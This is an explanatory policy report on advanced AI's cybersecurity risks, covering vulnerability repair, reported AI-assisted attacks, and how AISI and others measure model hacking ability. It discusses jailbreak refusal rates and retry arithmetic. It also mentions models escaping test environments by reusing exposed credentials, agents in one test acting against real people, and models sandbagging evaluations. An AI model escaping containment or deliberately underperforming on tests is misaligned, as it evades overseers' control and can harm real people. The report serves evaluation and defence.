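# Policy approaches to the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI: evaluation, controlled testing, vulnerability management and workforce training

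## What advanced AI changes in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them against intrusion, theft and disruption. Much of this work concerns mistakes in software. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. Finding serious vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them used to require rare specialists, who often spent weeks on the work. AI models can now do much of both jobs and help write the repairs.

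This double use makes policy difficult for governments, because a rule that keeps a capable model away from criminals may also keep it away from the hospital, bank or volunteer programmer who could have used it to find a flaw before the criminals did. In 2026 the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all adopted measures on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models available or under development at a given time. The measures cover testing models before release, choosing who gets them first, trying them out in isolated environments, repairing flaws faster, supporting open-source software and training staff. Most of them affect some stage between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

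### The life of a vulnerability

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a programmer working on a web browser sets aside 256 bytes of memory for an image caption and forgets to check that the caption fits. A longer caption overwrites other data in neighbouring memory. Hardly anyone writes captions that long, so the browser works and the flaw can go unnoticed for decades.

Eventually someone finds the flaw, either by reading the code or by feeding the browser malformed images until one makes it crash. If the developers do not yet know of the flaw, it is called a *zero-day*, because they have had zero days to fix it. The crash itself is only a nuisance. To turn it into an exploit, an attacker has to shape the caption so that the spilled bytes make the browser run the attacker's instructions. Modern browsers also confine the code that handles web pages in a *sandbox*, a compartment cut off from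 the rest of the computer, so the attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape it and perhaps a third to take over the operating system.

An honest finder reports the flaw instead, usually through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix the flaw and publishing it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The developers confirm the flaw, write a *patch* (a change to the code that removes it), check that the patch breaks nothing else and release it. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse, this work falls to the *maintainers*, the often unpaid people who look after the project and approve changes. Even after the release, the flaw remains on every computer whose owner has not installed the update. The patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and build an exploit to use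 on anyone who has not yet updated. *Remediation* covers all the work after discovery, from confirming the flaw to getting the fix installed.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster, since the same search finds the same flaw whoever runs it. Faster exploit-writing mostly helps attackers, though defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw needs urgent attention. Faster comparison of patches also helps attackers, so updates must reach users sooner. For defenders, AI can sort incoming reports and draft fixes, and the amount of repair work has grown. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,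 warns cyber chief*).

Of the steps in fixing a software flaw, installing the update benefits least from advanced AI. A hospital cannot restart its scanners whenever an update arrives, and a factory may have to test each update against old machinery. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. If discovery gets ten times faster and installation does not, the number of known but unpatched flaws will rise, at least for a while.

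Whether AI favours attack or defence overall is disputed, and the answer may depend on the period. An attacker needs only one working route, while a defender has to get a fix installed for every serious flaw. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). One reason is that defenders risk damaging their own networks if an AI agent misbehaves, whereas attackers risk damaging someone else's. The more hopeful view is that each old flaw maintainers remove is gone for good, so a period of very fast discovery could leave software much safer. Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of the Firefox browser, takes that view, and Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes him as saying that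 defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Both could be right, since Chismon's warning concerned the short term.

### Mythos and the response of governments

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to everyone. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing with eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to work on securing critical software (Anthropic, 2026).

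*Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026) quotes Anthropic's testers, who reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Anthropic also described Mythos Preview as the first model to get through the sandboxes of modern browsers and operating systems consistently. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the model for defense and shipped 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than twenty times its monthly average.

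The UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, also tested Claude Mythos Preview and found it to be "a step up over previous frontier models", according to its evaluation as quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, pointed to earlier progress, with sophisticated cyber capabilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It urged policymakers to treat the whole trajectory as a national security risk.

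Officials came to a similar view within weeks. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The United States issued Executive Order 14409 the same month, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 7 July. The Commission was also worried that companies outside the EU, which develop most frontier models, were deciding which European organisations could use them, often by unpublished criteria. British ministers announced further measures on 12 October.

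The public bodies that carry most of this work are:

- AI Office (EU): the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.
- ENISA (EU): the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, which supports member states and issues guidance.
- JRC (EU): the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.
- CISA (US): the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal systems and advises critical infrastructure.
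- NSA (US): the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency whose director determines which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409.
- CAISI (US): a Commerce Department centre, until 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements.
- FBI (US): the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which investigates attacks and publishes warnings about them.
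- AISI (UK): the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.
- NCSC (UK): the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cybersecurity and helps them with serious incidents.

### Evidence from real attacks

The AI-assisted attacks that officials described in late 2026 look different from the Mythos demonstrations and mostly involve what CISA calls *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let a language model run an attack. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), an operator sets a goal, and the framework splits it into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and picks the next move, working on many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

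ARTEX is the framework that officials mention most. It is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Attackers began using it within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but by then anyone could pass on a copy. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November, including 7,596 that first appeared after the takedown. Some of the 8,427 panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

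The broadest official finding is in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. However, the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

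Three weeks earlier, officials had said that they saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old, neglected weaknesses and have not yet made much use of the new ones. This reading is consistent with CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 1 December. The agency said that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, but let attackers reach more organisations by more routes.

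By then, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. Four days later, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" in the title because an executive order directs it to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

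In much of what the FBI describes, attackers tried common passwords on many accounts, tested stolen credentials and combined small mistakes in how organisations had configured their systems. These intrusions did not rely on a coding error like the one in the browser, so no patch from a software developer would have stopped them. This limits what faster vulnerability repair can achieve on its own.

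The Hacker News reports Microsoft's finding that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to try to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, tied the tool to another China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. In that case, a count of targets would greatly overstate the number of serious break-ins.

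In Japan, reports of personal data leaks through unauthorised access rose sharply in September and October 2026. Businesses filed between 163 and 235 reports a month from April to August, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) from the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. The total for the whole previous fiscal year was 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

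These figures do not show how much of the increase comes from AI, because they cover reported breaches of all kinds and the regulator's table does not sort attacks by method. The link to AI comes from press accounts such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which attributes many of the attacks to AI tools but gives no count. The table also groups reports by the month in which the regulator received them, so some of the October reports may concern earlier intrusions. When a company has handed its data to a contractor, both may report the same event. Such double counting matters more as breaches through contractors increase, and Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes that trend. The figures also leave out finance, telecommunications and government bodies, so the true total could well be higher. Even so, the fivefold increase in the daily rate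 is too large to dismiss as an artifact of how reports are counted.

The American evidence has the opposite weakness, because CISA and the FBI tie their incidents to AI but give no totals. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The current frameworks are also noisy, and some ARTEX traffic even contains the word "artex", so investigators will catch these attacks more easily than the work of someone who asked a chatbot to improve one script. Some of the attacks would have happened without AI, using older tools and more labour. There is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are real and increasing, but it does not support a percentage estimate.

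### Where policy can act

The earliest opportunity to act comes before a model's release, when only its developer has it. *Pre-deployment evaluation* measures the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards at that stage. AISI already does this work, Executive Order 14409 sets up a process for it in the United States, and the European Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. The tests need constant renewal. Two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network by 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

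A developer or government that knows a model is dangerous can still choose who gets it first. *Structured access* means releasing a model to selected users under conditions, as in Project Glasswing, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. This head start is temporary. The European Commission expects frontier capabilities to spread as open models improve, and a developer cannot take back an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The attacks that the NCSC described in November already relied partly on open-weight models, so controls on the next frontier model would do little about those attacks.

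Testing is itself risky, because a model capable enough to be worth testing may also be able to escape the test environment. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin noted. Governments therefore want *cyber ranges*, isolated simulations of networks in which attacks and defences can run without affecting real systems. ENISA and the JRC are to provide a European testing platform that includes them.

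Policy can shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it by coordinating reports, paying for maintenance of open-source code, or using AI on the government's own systems. Two British pilots that used AI in this way helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Policies that speed up fixes are also the most directly relevant to the attacks of late 2026, because those attacks targeted weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

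Closing vulnerabilities takes people, and their work is changing. The FBI now advises organisations to let their systems revoke stolen credentials and cut off affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards, because an attack can move faster than people can approve each step. Staff still have to decide in advance what the system may shut down, and notice when it has shut down the wrong thing.

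## How a model's hacking ability is measured before release

To measure a model's hacking ability, testers give it a task in a controlled environment and record whether it succeeds, how long it takes and how much computing power it uses. Developers test their own models this way, as do outside evaluators including AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

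A language model only produces text, so evaluators have to connect it to a computer through a program called a *scaffold* or *harness*. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, and the model then writes its next command. The model and scaffold together form an *agent*. Evaluators also limit how many *tokens*, or fragments of words, the model can read and write. A better scaffold or a higher token limit can raise the score a great deal, so the score depends on the set-up as well as the model.

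### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

Many evaluations borrow their tasks from *capture the flag* (CTF) competitions, in which people break into deliberately flawed systems to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a typical set-up. The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off space on a computer, and receives, for example, an encrypted secret or the address of a flawed web server. It runs a command, reads the result, updates its notes and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The evaluator then compares the agent's answer with the correct one and awards 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. The test is easy to repeat many times because nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

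AISI's "narrow" tasks are self-contained in the same way. AISI says they come in four levels of difficulty and cover skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

A puzzle can show that a model has a skill, but it contains a planted flaw, and the model can rely on it being there. A real intruder has to search a network that may have no usable flaw, choose among many leads and deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular therefore builds whole scenarios around *attack trees*, diagrams that show which steps an attacker must finish before trying others.

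Other tests use real software and measure two separate abilities, finding unknown flaws and exploiting known ones. The benchmark ExploitBench measures exploitation by giving the model a vulnerability and requiring a complete, working exploit. Discovery tests bear more directly on public danger because a success can mean a real zero-day, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. They are also harder to score. Evaluators who plant a flaw can tell whether the model missed it, but nobody knows how many flaws a real browser contains, and many of those a model reports may not exist. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but it is dangerous and the evaluator must then keep it secure. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a defensive version of this test, in which the institute's engineers had models search its own cloud platform for configuration mistakes.

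A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. In AISI's early ranges, which had no defenders, the model started with a foothold inside a small company network and had to reach a distant goal. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, so evaluators can compare how far models get even when they don't finish.

The realistic alternative is to test on a live network with its owner's consent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten professionals and seven AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers. Such a test can compare AI agents with people under real conditions, but a live network would be a risky place to first try an unreleased frontier model.

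### Help for human attackers, and safeguards

In all these tests, the model works alone. A criminal with little skill might instead use it as an adviser, and evaluators study that case with randomised trials of *uplift*, the change in what people can do with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

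AISI commissioned a trial from RAND, a US research institute, which reported the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation and vulnerability discovery, about half of them with AI tools. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

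In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the reversal. In the competition it describes, the human players' poor prompting often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did, and autonomous agents, which wrote their own prompts, came second overall. An uplift trial therefore partly measures how well people use a tool, and its result can go out of date when the tool changes from a chatbot into an agent. It still shows what a person of a given skill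 gains from the tool, which autonomous tests cannot do.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model refuses *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get forbidden help despite its safeguards. The evaluator leaves the safeguards on, whereas capability tests often turn them off so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses internal and external jailbreak testers, and checks each new model against jailbreaks that worked before.

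A refusal rate covers only the jailbreaks in the test, so a model that scores well may still fail against new ones. The rate matters even less for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

### The time horizon

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a score of 60% on easy tasks may reflect less ability than 20% on hard ones. The *time horizon* puts the results on a common scale. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon might take only twenty minutes to finish a task that would take an expert eight hours.

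To estimate it, evaluators collect tasks of many lengths, run the model on them and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve. For a task that takes an expert *t* hours,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here *a* sets the model's overall chance of success (it alone determines the chance on a one-hour task), and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length *t* at which a − b log₂ t equals zero, because exp(0) is 1 and the probability is then 1/2. Solving for *t* gives 2^(a/b).

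With a = 3 and b = 1, the 50% horizon is 2³, or 8 hours. For a 16-hour task, log₂ t is 4, so a − b log₂ t is −1 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. For a 4-hour task, it is about 73%. The model will therefore solve some tasks much longer than its horizon and fail some that are much shorter.

The horizon also depends on the chosen success threshold. For 80% reliability, a − b log₂ t has to equal ln 4, about 1.39, which gives a horizon of just over three hours. Two evaluators using different thresholds could therefore correctly describe this same model as an eight-hour model and a three-hour model.

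Fitting the curve well requires tasks across the whole range of lengths, so *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* combines five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take a person less than a minute to CTF challenges that take hours. Old models would fail every task if the short ones were left out, and new models would pass every task if the long ones were, so the data would hardly constrain the curve.

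AISI's version, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, uses its narrow tasks, an 80% threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by almost 6. When AISI left out any single model, the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

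Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI ran out of hard tasks. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and matched this on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. If success does not fall as tasks get longer, the data cannot determine *b* in the formula, and the estimated horizon depends on tasks that are not in the test. AISI therefore gives very wide upper error bars for these models and does not say whether the trend has sped up.

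### Why the number of attempts matters

Success rates usually refer to one attempt, but an attacker can often try again, so a model with a low success rate may still be quite reliable for an attacker who keeps trying. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but further attempts would not help it. Evaluators therefore need to run the same task repeatedly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found large differences between runs, which suggests that retrying helped at least some of the time. It also found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences, so in a real network, early attempts may alert defenders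 before a later one begins.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes twenty has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. However, one answer is seldom enough for a whole attack, and the developer may notice the refused attempts. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

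When a test has only a few runs, luck can strongly affect the measured success rate. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out only a true rate below about 78%, at the same confidence level.

### Results from AISI and CAISI

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later tested a checkpoint saved further along in the same model's development, which also finished Cooling Tower, a test no model had solved before. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in these tests, forty times the limit in its time-horizon work, and found that performance would probably still improve with a higher limit.

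AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path for models to find.

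The model started on a computer with access to the network but no login for the company's systems. It was told only to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's main administrator account. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) report the results for Zero Energy, which appear below beside those for the earlier ranges.

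| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no solution |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
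| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

With ten runs each, chance could easily explain the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but not the gap on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

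According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using their knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, compares the model's success rate on ExploitBench with those of other models and gives 95% confidence intervals. When two governments use the same benchmark and state the uncertainty, others can see whether a difference between models is more than noise.

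AISI has also tracked how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has broadly held while models' hacking ability has risen. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, roughly matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. The gap gives policymakers a rough estimate of how long restricting a closed model can delay the spread of its abilities.

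### From a test score to a real danger

When a model solves the range, an official who concludes that criminals could use it to break into real companies has to assume that the test brought out the model's ability, that the range resembled real targets, that the model behaved as it would elsewhere, and that criminals can get the model and make it cooperate. An official who infers from a low score that the model is safe relies even more on the test having brought out its ability and on the model having behaved as it would elsewhere.

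Low scores are most likely to mislead when testers do too little *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's abilities. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Earlier work by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found a similar effect with Incalmo, their toolkit for translating a model's general ideas about an attack into exact computer commands. With Incalmo, models without special security training succeeded in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. In both cases, a government that had classed models as safe based on their unaided scores would have been wrong.

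AISI presents its time horizons as deliberate underestimates. The token limit and simple scaffold hold scores down but let AISI compare models over time, and it runs the cyber ranges with much larger token budgets. This approach is reasonable for tracking a trend but less helpful for a decision about one model, because no budget is large enough to prove that a failure reflects inability. Safety measures that real attackers don't face can also limit how much of a model's ability a test reveals. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access after agents in one of its tests acted against real people.

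Weak realism mostly pushes the other way. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defences, so success there shows that a model can attack a network where nobody is watching. Zero Energy answers part of this objection, but AISI lists many remaining differences from a real company:

- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation.
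- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network had no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the model pose as a machine inside the network and skip the stage of breaking in from outside.

The router mistake weakens the result most because it gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, though they still had to defeat the hardened services inside. The range had no old machines or careless users, which made it harder than many real networks. Zero Energy is good evidence that these models can do original work against strong technical defences, but weaker evidence that they could do so unnoticed.

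Models may have improved least at stealth. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such tests cost much more and that the result will depend on how good the defenders are. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

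Sperisen and colleagues also came across a more mundane problem. One model took advantage of the progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. An evaluator who does not fully reset the environment between runs will credit the second model with the first one's work. (The same behaviour would help attackers in real networks that someone has already broken into and only partly repaired.)

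Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model. On a version with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the older ones during training. If it had, the 100% partly reflects memory, and the 39% is a better guide to how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about. Evaluators can keep replacing old tasks with new ones, as OpenAI did here and AISI did with its ranges, but Zero Energy took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI tested the new models on it.

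A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then attack a simulated company more freely than it would a real one, or *sandbag*, which means performing below its ability. Sandbagging affects failures far more than successes, because a model can deliberately fail to find a password hash but cannot recover one without the necessary skill. The Zero Energy successes therefore still count as evidence of ability, but any finding that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills is less certain. Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in the record of a run. OpenAI monitors the full course of its models' work, including their written reasoning, though this helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

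Developers and governments still have to turn such evidence into a decision. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The American threshold for covered models is based on a classified benchmark.

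The two findings are compatible if "hardened" means something different in each. Zero Energy fits the second condition fairly well, since the models received a goal and invented their own methods. But it is one simulated network with known gaps, and it does not establish the first condition. A cautious regulator could still reasonably act on it, because waiting for proof that models can hack many real critical systems would mean waiting until the danger was obvious to everyone.

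AISI did not test whether criminals could use this ability. It ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards off and did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A typical solution cost $168, which would deter few serious criminals, so preventing misuse depends mostly on who can access the models and on their safeguards. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, treated them as a change in the risk for all organisations, whether or not they use AI.

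## Which models must be evaluated, and who decides

AISI could test the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off because OpenAI cooperated. A government that wants such tests even when a developer is unwilling needs a *threshold*, a rule for deciding which models the scheme covers. It also needs a *duty to submit*, a legal obligation on developers to give an evaluator the model, or information about it, by a certain time.

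The EU has a threshold and places several binding duties on developers, but they do not have to send every new model to the government. The US federal government has a classified threshold but places no binding duties on them. The UK has no threshold or binding duties and relies on agreements between AISI and developers.

| | European Union | United States (federal) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
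| Threshold | Mainly training computation, above 10²⁵ operations | Classified test of cyber capability | None in law |
| Who designates a model | European Commission | Director of the NSA | Nobody |
| Main evaluators | The developer and outside evaluators, with the AI Office able to step in | Federal agencies | AISI |
| Can a developer refuse? | No, it risks a fine | Yes | Yes |

### Computing power or hacking ability

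The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with *systemic risk*, meaning their unusual capabilities could seriously harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

A common estimate of training computation is

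C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens the model reads in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it just over the line. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model needs 9 × 10²⁴ and falls just under, though the two versions might be equally good at hacking. The Act allows for such cases. A developer above the line can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line because of its capabilities or reach.

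Developers can estimate training computation before training starts, so they know early which duties will apply. They also can't lower the figure by testing the model with a weak scaffold. But computation is only a rough guide to hacking ability, and it becomes less reliable as better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

Executive Order 14409 uses measured cyber ability instead. This tracks the danger more closely, but it is subject to all the problems of testing, including poor elicitation and sandbagging. It also can't be applied until a model exists to test. Because the American test is classified, a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model is covered.

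### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that they are building a model with systemic risk. The Commission counts misuse of AI for cyberattacks among these risks. Developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

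Under the EU system, developers do most of the evaluation themselves and report on it to the AI Office, but they do not need official approval to release a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details and is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed it. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means.

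Under the Code, developers must test their models themselves and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. They must give the AI Office any outside evaluation reports they have, along with a *Model Report* on the model's risks and safeguards. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least roughly as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

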